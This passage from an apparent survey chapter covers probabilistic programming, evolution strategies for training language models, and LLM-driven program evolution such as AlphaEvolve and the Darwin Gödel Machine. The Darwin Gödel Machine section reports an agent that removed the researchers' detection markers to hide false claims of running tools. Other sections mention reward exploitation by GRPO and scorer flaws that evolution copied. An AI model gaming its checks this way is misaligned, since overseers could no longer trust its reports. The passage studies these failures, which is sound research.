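Other researchers want to scale up programs as an alternative to large networks. They use probabilistic programming, which infers a program's random choices from the data. Suppose a program picks a fair coin with probability 90% and a two-headed coin with probability 10%, then flips it five times. If all five flips are heads, the probability that it picked the two-headed coin rises to 78%. Anyone can read the program, see which assumptions led to that answer, and change them.

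ProbComp (2026), the Probabilistic Computation Project, calls its plan an "alternative shot-on-goal for AGI". Engineers would write part of the code, and software would learn another part from data and generate the rest from plain-language descriptions. The project says its tools, which come largely from MIT, need about 20 times fewer lines of code than versions handwritten by experts and run at least as fast. It also expects special chips to use 100 to 10,000 times less power on this kind of work, and hopes for systems that learn in real time on tens of watts.

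These are ProbComp's own figures. It also reports beating machine learning in several application domains, which is encouraging, but those domains are far from covering most cognitive work. The case for special chips is better here than for sampling a network's weights, because ProbComp intends to replace the network with another kind of model. But if the search for new code remains exponential in the code's length, a 10,000-fold saving extends the search to programs only about 13 bits longer. ProbComp's plan is at least more modest than Ben Vigoda's 2017 forecast, since the plan includes deep learning.

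### Who supplies the language

The same objection applies to all of this work. Somebody has to choose the programming language, and a well-chosen language can already contain most of what the system is supposed to learn. Rule and colleagues concede that every model would probably have scored much higher if they had added the target rules as commands. *Towards a universal language of concepts* explains that researchers keep designing separate languages for separate kinds of concept because the full space of programs is infinite and a narrower one is easier to search. A highly capable general system can't have an expert design a new language for each problem.

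One reply is that the learner could extend its own language by saving useful pieces of code as new commands. Rule and colleagues think this is a start but not enough.

The stronger reply is that language models now write the programs, in general-purpose languages such as Python. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of writing the right program on each attempt. That is about 2^(−10), so in Solomonoff's terms the program is only 10 bits long, even if it fills a page. A thousand attempts will probably produce it, and a good set of tests can identify it. The model learned this short encoding from code written by millions of programmers, so nobody had to design it. Systems that evolve programs, such as AlphaEvolve, rely on language models for the same reason.

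Rule and colleagues tested one such model, Codex, which learned only about as many list rules as a person at the 25th percentile. But Codex dates from 2021, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 wrote and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help.

This reply largely answers the objection, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that programs would replace networks. The gradient-trained network now does the difficult part, guessing the program, and an ordinary computer just runs it. The network's guesses are also likely to be worst where nobody has written similar code before. There, a program that is 10 bits long given an expert's knowledge may still be 100 bits long given what the model has learned, in which case sampling won't find it.

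## Training networks by evolution instead of gradients

Small random changes often break a program, but they usually make a neural network only slightly better or worse. Evolution strategies rely on this, and since 2025 researchers have scaled them up from networks with a few million weights to language models with billions.

### A slope from random noise

Let F(w) be the score of a network with weights w. Evolution strategies don't try to raise F itself. They raise the average score of copies with noise added to every weight,

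F_σ(w) = E[F(w + σε)],

where ε is a list of independent draws from a standard bell curve, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. This average adds up, over every possible copy v, the score F(v) times the probability density of v, which is a bell curve centred on w. If we move w, the scores stay as they are and only the densities change. The slope of a bell curve with respect to its centre is the curve itself times (v − w)/σ², which equals ε/σ. So

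∇F_σ(w) = (1/σ) E[F(w + σε) ε].

Averaging F(w + σε)ε over N random copies estimates this slope. The sine-wave example uses the same update rule, except that it replaces F with standardised scores and absorbs 1/σ into the learning rate.

The method doesn't need the derivative of F, so F can have jumps. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and passes a test, scoring 1, only if w is above zero. At w = −1, the score and its slope are both 0, so gradient descent would leave the weight unchanged. But with σ = 1, about 16% of noisy copies pass, and the smoothed score has a slope of 0.24, so following it increases w towards a passing value.

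### What a billion weights do to the estimate

The estimate is noisy, and the noise gets worse as the network grows. Suppose F is roughly a straight slope near w, with gradient g, and we subtract the average score before weighting the copies. The estimate is then proportional to the average of (g·ε)ε. Choose the axes so that g has length 1 and points along the first one. The first component of the estimate is the average of ε₁², which is close to 1. Every other component is an average of products ε₁εⱼ, which should be zero but is typically about 1/√N in size. A network with d weights has d − 1 of these components, with a combined length of about √(d/N). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

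√(N/(N + d)).

For the 90-weight sine-wave network and 30 copies, this is 0.5. For a billion weights and a million copies, it is 0.03, an angle of about 88 degrees, so almost all of the step is perpendicular to the gradient.

Such steps can still work, because progress along the gradient adds up while the sideways errors partly cancel. With a cosine of 0.03, the total progress matches the accumulated sideways error after about 1,000 steps, if the gradient stays roughly the same. By then the algorithm has tested a billion copies, as many as the network has weights.

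This calculation treats every direction as equally important, but moving in some directions doesn't affect the score. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out that how well evolution strategies work depends on the difficulty of the problem, not the number of weights. For example, if we give a linear model two copies of each input, it has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, and evolution strategies behave exactly as before once we rescale the noise and the learning rate.

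### The 2017 revival

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train small networks to play 51 Atari games and control simulated robots. On Atari, the method beat A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm, in 23 games and lost in 28. It needed about three times as much play as A3C but a similar amount of computation, because it skipped the backward pass and didn't need a second network to estimate future rewards.

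The main advantage of evolution strategies was that they ran well on many machines at once. The machines generate their noise from shared random seeds, so each can reconstruct the others' noise and only has to send the score of its own copy of the network, a single number. With 1,440 processor cores, Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on 18 cores.

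"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" gives a reason to prefer evolution for long tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds randomness to every action, so the noise in its gradient estimate grows with the number of actions. Evolution strategies add randomness only once per attempt, to the weights, so this noise doesn't grow with the number of actions.

### Noise that suits a graphics processor

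Running a network forwards is efficient on a GPU only if many inputs share the same weights. An H100, a GPU common in AI data centres, can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. It normally reads a matrix of weights once and applies it to hundreds of inputs. If each input needs a different noisy copy of the weights, the GPU must read a new matrix each time, does less than one operation per byte, and spends most of its time waiting for memory.

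Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this problem with a method called EGGROLL. Instead of drawing a separate random number for every weight in a matrix M, EGGROLL draws two random lists, a and b, and uses their product abᵀ as the noise. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs then needs 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. For an input u, the noisy layer computes

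(M + σabᵀ)u = Mu + σ(b·u)a.

The GPU can calculate Mu for all the copies together, as in ordinary use, and the second term adds only about 0.03% to the computation. Each noise matrix has a rank of only 1, but the weighted average of thousands of them can change the layer in any direction.

In a timing test on a single 8,192-wide layer, with separate noise for each input, EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference and over a hundred times as fast as standard evolution strategies. Standard evolution strategies can also use a GPU efficiently if they test each noisy copy of the network on several hundred inputs, so the hundredfold gain applies to very large populations, not to every use of the method.

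Sarkar and colleagues also prove that EGGROLL's update approaches the true gradient as the network grows, provided the noise shrinks fast enough and some smoothness conditions hold. The result resembles the one for the neural tangent kernel, in which very wide networks behave almost linearly. But Sarkar and colleagues' result applies to the average over infinitely many copies, so it doesn't remove the sampling error in the cosine formula, which is nearly the same for rank-1 noise.

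### An integer-only language model

One experiment used EGGROLL to train a language model called EGG from random weights. EGG stores every weight as a whole number from −127 to 127 and never uses fractions during training. It is a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. It has no activation functions, because clipping results that exceed the allowed range already makes it nonlinear. Backpropagation would work poorly on it, because rounding to whole numbers usually erases tiny changes.

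With a population of 1,048,576 on a single GPU, EGG reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation. Bits per byte measure how badly a model predicts each character, so lower is better. At these losses, EGG typically gave the correct character a probability of 9.5%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer.

It would be wrong to conclude that evolution beats backpropagation at training language models:

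| | EGG | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training rule | EGGROLL | Backpropagation with stochastic gradient descent |
| Network | Recurrent, 6 layers, 256 wide | Transformer, 6 layers, 256 wide |
| Numbers | 8-bit integers | 32-bit fractions |
| Text per step | 16 sequences | 16 sequences |
| GPU time | About 180 times as much | Baseline |
| Test loss | 3.40 | 3.58 |

The two runs differ in architecture and number format as well as in the training rule. Sarkar and colleagues' formula for EGG's size gives about 4.9 million weights, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion. Developers normally train transformers with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and usually works much better on them than plain stochastic gradient descent. A fairer baseline would use Adam and get 180 times the GPU time, for a bigger network or more passes through the text.

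Both losses are also poor compared with Chinchilla's predicted loss, which is about 0.7 bits per byte at roughly four characters per token, though that figure is for different text.

Sarkar and colleagues present the result more modestly, as a sign that extra computation can make up for limited data. They found that even this has limits, since a population needs about one sequence of text for every 4,096 copies to get near its best result. With only four sequences per step, a million copies did no better than 262,144. EGG does show that evolution can stably train an integer-only language model from scratch, which is new and could matter for hardware.

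### Fine-tuning with 30 copies

Fine-tuning a network by evolution is much easier than training one from scratch, because gradient descent has already trained the starting network. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per step on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.00007, so the method should fail if every direction in parameter space matters.

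In the main test, Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for R1-Zero. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of the training examples to match reinforcement learning.

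However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO and found the opposite ranking. The table shows Countdown accuracy for the two models that both groups tested. It uses the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO settings.

| Model | Tested by | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
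|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Abdi and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies on four tasks and two models, and found GRPO ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. GRPO's accuracy changed far more from the original results than that of evolution strategies, so much of evolution strategies' original advantage probably came from a weak GRPO baseline.

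EGGROLL's results are also close to those of reinforcement learning. On five sets of maths problems, it raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 28.0% to 41.4%, the same average that another group had reported for reinforcement learning in a similar set-up. EGGROLL did better on MATH500 (75.8% against 67.4%) and worse on MinervaMath (31.3% against 40.1%).

EGGROLL beat GRPO more clearly when both had the same hardware and time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL stores nothing for a backward pass, which frees memory to run more attempts at once. In a larger experiment on school-level maths, it ran 8,192 attempts in parallel on eight GPUs, while GRPO ran 256. RWKV-7 suits this approach especially well because it is a recurrent model whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

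The two methods may also improve different things. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared them using the same amount of computation, measuring how often a model solved a problem on one attempt and at least once in 32. On competition maths, GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's single-attempt score from 47.7% to 52.9%, while evolution strategies raised it to 49.9%. With 32 attempts, the score rose from 77.4% to 78.0% with GRPO and to 78.9% with evolution strategies.

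This fits the suspicion that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favor answers it could already give, which also makes its answers more alike. But the gaps are small, and evolution didn't always help. It lowered the average single-attempt score of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model Ba and colleagues tested, from 60.1% to 59.6%.

### Why so few copies are enough

Evolution most likely works with just 30 copies because only a few directions of change in the weights matter when a trained model learns a narrow task. Ba and colleagues tested this by undoing the smallest changes that evolution had made to the weights. They could undo most of the changes with little loss of accuracy on the task, so those changes were mostly noise.

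They also report that larger models need smaller populations, whereas the formula predicts the opposite when every direction matters. Increasing the population from 16 to 64 raised the training score by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. This result is encouraging, but it needs to be tested on a harder task because the larger model was already scoring about 0.90, which left it much less room to improve.

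### Forgetting

Noise that doesn't affect the training task may still damage the model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown examples and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense that asks which ending best fits a short description. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy was close to its peak after about 200 steps. Further training barely improved it, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

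Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and spread of the changes. After 500 steps, evolution had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. It had also changed most of them, whereas GRPO left about 95% almost unchanged. We would expect this from steps that are nearly all sideways. The researchers acknowledge that a population larger than 30 would reduce the randomness, and that they measured forgetting on only one earlier skill.

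In August 2026, Ba and colleagues disputed the conclusion. Their evolved models had also moved over 40 times as far as the GRPO versions, but mostly kept their performance on tasks outside the training data. With 32 attempts per problem, all three models trained on school-level maths had a higher average on these tasks after evolution and a lower one after GRPO. They think Abdi and colleagues' model overfitted its small training set.

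Both groups could be right. Ba and colleagues made only one or two passes through much larger data sets, while the damage in the earlier experiment grew mainly after the model had stopped improving. So large movements don't always cause forgetting, but they leave old skills less protected. This matters most for continual learning. Evolution needs little memory, which makes it attractive for updating a model after release, but such a model would go through many rounds of training, often on small amounts of data. Ba and colleagues worry that the model might keep some abilities better than others over repeated updates.

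### Where evolution has an advantage

Evolution's most obvious use is for objectives without gradients, but reinforcement learning already covers many of these. Reinforcement learning needs gradients of the model's own probabilities, not of the reward, so it can learn from a pass or fail. Evolution can go further when a component inside the system, such as a symbolic calculator or the rounding in EGG, has no usable gradient.

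Evolution also makes it easy to score several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses it to compare a model's answer with the model's separate reply about whether it knows the answer. Sarkar and colleagues used it to reward a model for solving a problem at least once in four attempts, and the model's answers became more varied.

Evolution may also be less prone to exploiting flaws in the reward. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of nonsense symbols unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Evolution strategies never did this in their tests, even without a penalty. They suggest this is because evolution optimises the average reward across many similar networks, and a trick that works for only one of them doesn't raise that average much. This is plausible,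 but a trick that survived small changes to the weights would still earn a high reward.

The case for using evolution on low-precision hardware is stronger. Chips do 8-bit integer arithmetic quickly and with little energy, and evolution can train a network in the number format it will use after release. Sarkar and colleagues also compressed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model to 8 bits, after which it could no longer solve any of the school-level maths problems. Training with EGGROLL restored some of that ability.

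Evolution also requires machines to exchange much less data than gradient training does. EGGROLL reduces the scores of each pair of opposite perturbations to better, worse or equal, and packs five such results into a byte. A population of a million needs only about 105 kilobytes per update, however large the model is. The gradient for a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per number, is 140 gigabytes. Evolution could therefore use scattered machines with slow connections, which are hard to combine for gradient training.

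Even so, evolution is not competitive for pre-training a large transformer, where backpropagation can compute the gradient with about as much computation as three forward passes. EGG was trained with about one copy for every five weights. At that ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 15 billion copies per update. If each copy processed 100 tokens, as in EGG's training, a single update would take about a third of the computation used to train Chinchilla. The population could be much smaller if few directions mattered in pre-training, as seems to be true in fine-tuning. But in EGG's training, small populations did much worse than large ones.

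## Evolving algorithms, architectures and environments

In evolution strategies, people choose the network, the tasks and the update rule, and evolution only adjusts the weights. Some researchers want evolution to design those parts too, because biological evolution produced the human brain without a designer. Others have a more practical aim and use evolution to improve programs that a language model writes.

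### The argument from biological evolution

Clune (2019) makes the boldest version of this argument in *AI-GAs*, writing that letting an algorithm learn everything that general AI requires is "the only approach that we are certain can work" because it has already worked on Earth. Darwinian evolution is a very simple process, but it started with simple replicators and eventually produced human minds. To conclude that we could do the same on a computer, we also have to assume that evolution's success wasn't a freak accident and that we could have enough computing power.

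Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the first assumption in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). If evolution produces intelligent life on only one suitable planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves will still live on a planet where it did, but an engineer who reran the process once would almost certainly fail. How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a disputed point in probability theory. On one view, we should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist, so our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. On another, a hypothesis only has to make it likely that some observers exist, which is likely in a large enough universe even if intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a trillion.

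Other species provide evidence with less of this bias, because we would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses had become clever. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had a very simple nervous system, and both lineages developed flexible problem-solving, so this step is probably not a rare accident. The comparison doesn't show how likely the final step to language and science was, which only one known lineage has taken.

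On the second assumption, Ajeya Cotra estimated in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines that repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. She put the time since the first neurons on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds (a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶). She multiplied this by 10²⁵ operations a second for all the nervous systems alive at any one time, treating them as 10²¹ animals that each compute about as much as a tiny worm, 10⁴ operations a second. The total is about 170 quadrillion times the computation used to train Chinchilla. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so at that efficiency repeating evolution would use as much energy as the world, at its current rate, consumes in over 100 million years.

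Each of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The estimate also counts only nervous systems, so it leaves out the computation engineers would need to simulate some substitute for weather, food and predators. It could also be too high, because it assumes that engineers would be no more efficient than natural selection. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

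Researchers can probably take large shortcuts that were unavailable to natural selection. Natural selection favored reproduction, so it mostly optimized things like immune systems and digestion, and testing a single animal often took years. Researchers can select directly for problem-solving, discard bad candidates within seconds, and train the good ones with gradient descent.

But a shortcut might also leave out something important. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, argue that today's machine learning resembles the dominant 20th-century theory of evolution, which left out how organisms grow. A genome encodes processes of development, not a blueprint, and a small change in when or where a gene is active can have a large, orderly effect. In one fruit fly experiment, changing the pathways that regulate eye development produced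 fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. Evolution can therefore reuse an organ without inventing it again. Most genetic algorithms only tune a structure that somebody defined beforehand. An artificial version of evolution that lacks this kind of reuse could need more attempts than nature did.

Nobody knows the net effect of these corrections. The argument gives decent support to the claim that evolution could produce general AI with enough resources, but hardly any to the claim that it will do so before other approaches.

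### AI-generating algorithms

Clune thinks that, on balance, evolution's general strategy is more likely to produce general AI first than what he calls the manual path, though he considers the two roughly equally promising. On the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then combine them. His partial list of possible blocks has more than 50 entries, including attention, planning, causal reasoning and theory of mind. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined about six to thirteen blocks.

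He would rather build an *AI-generating algorithm*, which starts from simple ingredients and learns how to produce general AI. It has three parts:

- **Learned architectures.** A search process designs the network. When Clune wrote, an architecture found this way held the record on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test.
- **Learned learning algorithms.** An outer process improves the rule by which a network learns, so that the network learns new tasks faster.
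- **Generated environments.** The system invents its own training tasks and makes them harder as its agents improve.

Clune considers the third part the hardest and the least studied. POET, his group's first step in this direction, evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current walkers, and regularly tries walkers on one another's courses, since a skill learned on one may help with another.

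Clune's outer process doesn't have to be evolution in the strict sense, and gradient descent can do much of the optimization inside it. He takes from biology the idea that nobody should design by hand what an algorithm could learn. His main evidence is computer vision, one of Sutton's examples, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

Developments since 2019 support this principle more than they support Clune's forecast. Language models picked up some of the abilities on his list, such as a degree of planning, without anyone building a module for each. But people designed the transformer and chose gradient descent, without an outer search over learning algorithms. The third part of his proposal, generating training environments, has held up best. Developers now need a steady supply of reinforcement learning tasks, so an algorithm that could generate good ones would be very valuable,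 whatever kind of learner it trained.

### Will a search design the learning algorithm?

Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people will write the learning algorithm themselves. He rejects a scenario in which an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is an AGI by itself once the search has finished. He thinks any two of these features could well occur together, but not all three.

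He prefers to compare the human genome to the source code that engineers write. The engineers then take the place of evolution, running the training code corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained model corresponds to an adult.

One of his reasons is historical. People developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics and then tinkering, rather than by breeding thousands of generations of aircraft. Similarly, people invented and programmed all the well-known learning algorithms.

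He also argues more generally that automated design works best for an algorithm that is complicated and takes little computation to run. An image classifier fits because it needs countless details about what trucks look like, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few simple principles, and testing one properly may take weeks on a supercomputer. At two weeks per test, a million tests on one machine would take over 38,000 years.

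One objection is that researchers already use machine learning to improve learning algorithms. Byrnes replies that such work mostly adjusts a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote, so people still do most of the design. Another objection is that gradient descent gave GPT-3 the ability to learn from its context. He grants that this is a kind of learning but doubts that it's the kind AGI needs, for much the same reasons as in his later argument about continual learning. Some people also ask why evolution took so long if a simple learning algorithm is enough. He answers that early humans had no stock of ideas to learn from, whereas an AI can start with all of ours.

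AutoML-Zero, by Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020), is probably the best counterexample to his historical claim. It evolves short programs, each with one part that sets up its memory, one that makes predictions and one that learns. All three parts start empty, and mutations insert, delete or change basic mathematical operations. Each program is scored on its accuracy on small image-classification tasks. Evolution found linear models and later a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, and it added refinements such as normalised gradients.

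AutoML-Zero shows that a search can invent a learning algorithm almost from scratch. It also suggests that testing candidates on tiny tasks, and trying only the best ones on larger tasks, could avoid the 38,000 years. But it mostly rediscovered methods that people had known for decades, and the rule that works best on tiny tasks may not work best at scale. Byrnes's prediction still looks right for the main design of today's systems but less secure for the details, and the outer search now has a much better source of ideas than random mutation.

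### When a language model proposes the mutations

Language models are trained on a great deal of code, so their changes to a program, unlike random ones, usually run and often make sense. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was the first well-known system to use such changes to discover new mathematics. The user writes a program with one function missing and another program that scores the result. FunSearch prompts a language model to improve on some of the best versions of the function so far, then runs the new version and saves it with its score.

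Its best-known result was a large cap set, a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line. The set had 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, it would take about 24 runs to have an even chance of finding the set.

AlphaEvolve extends the method to whole files with hundreds of lines of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

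1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with several other programs as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user has supplied.
3. Have a language model propose edits, each of which names a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
4. Apply the edits and run the new program through the user's scoring code, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
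5. Store the new program and its scores in the database, and repeat.

AlphaEvolve used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to generate most of its proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones. It needed only thousands of proposals, compared with millions for FunSearch. Unlike FunSearch, which gained nothing from larger models, AlphaEvolve performed better with better language models.

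AlphaEvolve gets its mutations from a network that has already learned from human work, while natural selection had no such source of knowledge. AlphaEvolve's success is therefore weak evidence for the biological argument that evolution could produce intelligence from nothing.

### What AlphaEvolve found

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on both the blocks and the numbers within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. If we apply each method recursively to large matrices, doubling their size multiplies the work by 6.93 with AlphaEvolve's method and by 7 with Strassen's.

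AlphaEvolve evolved a program that used gradient descent to search for the 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind (2025) says the changes to that program took 15 mutations. Evolution, a language model and gradient descent all contributed, so the result is hard to credit to any one of them alone.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) doubts that the result matters much in practice. The method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers, and each complex multiplication takes three real multiplications. By his count, real matrices could therefore need from 50 to 144 real multiplications. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic solved this problem by converting AlphaEvolve's method into one that also takes 48 multiplications but uses only rational coefficients. Davis is still right that mathematicians already know methods that are much faster in theory, though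 completely impractical.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One improvement was on the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, where the previous best was 592 and the proven upper limit is 868. At Google, its programs recovered 0.7% of data-centre resources and cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

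Davis considers the practical gains impressive and the number of different problems a real advance over FunSearch. But he complains that Google DeepMind didn't list the problems where AlphaEvolve failed to improve on the record, or reveal how much human effort the successes took. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts on some later projects spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

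### Agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this kind of loop to the agent that does the editing. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

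The system keeps an archive of coding agents that all run on the same frozen language model. It picks one, has it study its own failures and modify its own code, and then tests the new agent on programming tasks. Any agent that still works can join the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later improvement may build on it. Over 80 rounds, the best score on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

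The improvements included better tools for editing files and a step that generates several solutions and chooses between them. Such changes can help a lot, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness also showed. But they left the language model's weights and learning rule unchanged, so this is a long way from an AI that designs its successor. In one experiment, an agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming that it had run tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

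Testing agents is also noisy. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined systems that design a series of model calls for solving competition maths problems. The designs scored more than 10 percentage points lower on a new set of problems than on the problems used to select them. Taking the most common of several answers lost about 5 points and did better on the new set. Some of the winning designs had been lucky. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 20% to 50%, but it could easily explain a rise of a few points.

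### Does the evolution matter?

A system like AlphaEvolve combines a language model, a scorer, a well-posed problem and an evolutionary search. We can find out what the search contributes by removing it and giving the rest the same budget.

Gideoni and colleagues did this for nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each. Their simplest baseline asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. A second baseline showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system. Higher is better for all four problems in this table:

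| Problem | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | With earlier programs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second baseline did so on six. These counts are rough because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The choice of method may still matter, since none of the $20 searches came close to 593 on the kissing problem. However, we can't tell whether AlphaEvolve's lead there came from its search, a bigger budget or better advice from mathematicians.

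The way people set up the problem made a bigger difference. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, similarly found that a good formulation could decide whether AlphaEvolve made progress.

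*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a search that keeps selection but removes the complicated parts. A model repeatedly edits the best program so far, and the edited version replaces that program whenever it does at least as well. With a model of only 20 billion parameters, this method slightly beat AlphaEvolve at packing circles in under five hours on eight H100s. It also narrowly won on another problem, but it did clearly worse on sums and differences of sets. When Beck and colleagues used evolution strategies to train the model's weights during the search, the model's average program improved but its best one got worse.

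Hill sampling is still a form of evolution, with one parent per generation, so its success is evidence against using large archives and separate populations more than against selection itself. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested this more thoroughly, with 30 versions of the search, four language models, three problems and over 3.1 million proposals. No version was reliably best. Enlarging the archive alone did not help significantly, and variants of OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler methods. Gupta, Lei and colleagues suggest starting several kinds of search and moving the budget to whichever does well early on.

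Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), however, found in *ShinkaEvolve* that choosing parents at random, with better programs more likely to be chosen, worked better than always editing the best program. The latter improved quickly and then got stuck. Beck and colleagues may have avoided this by sampling up to 512 edits in each round. Which method works better probably depends on the problem and the budget.

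### Counting tokens and catching cheats

Most of these comparisons are flawed because they count proposals or model calls rather than tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. On average, an evolutionary proposal used almost six times as many tokens as an independently generated program, because the prompt includes earlier programs and some proposals need several calls. With equal tokens, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, marginally behind in one, and ahead by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem.

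Their table suggests that the choice of unit matters less than the title implies. Evolution's average advantage was 9% with equal proposals and 7% with equal tokens, once they had excluded invalid programs, so its lead was small on most tasks even by the usual measure. They also stopped the comparison at the number of tokens their independent programs had used. By then independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so longer runs might favour evolution more. On Heilbronn, each good program seems able to lead to a better one for a long time, which is where we would expect selection to help.

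Excluding invalid programs made a much bigger difference on one task, scheduling 300 database transactions. One evolutionary method appeared to be five times as good as independent sampling because the scorer had accepted its winning program, which scheduled only three of the transactions. Among valid programs, the method's advantage was 2%. Evolution makes the effect of such scoring flaws worse because it copies whatever scores well. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick.

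Single runs can also give a misleading ranking of methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same group compared three methods on a network-planning task. One method came last when each had one run, but first when each had 40 runs and kept its best result. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs.

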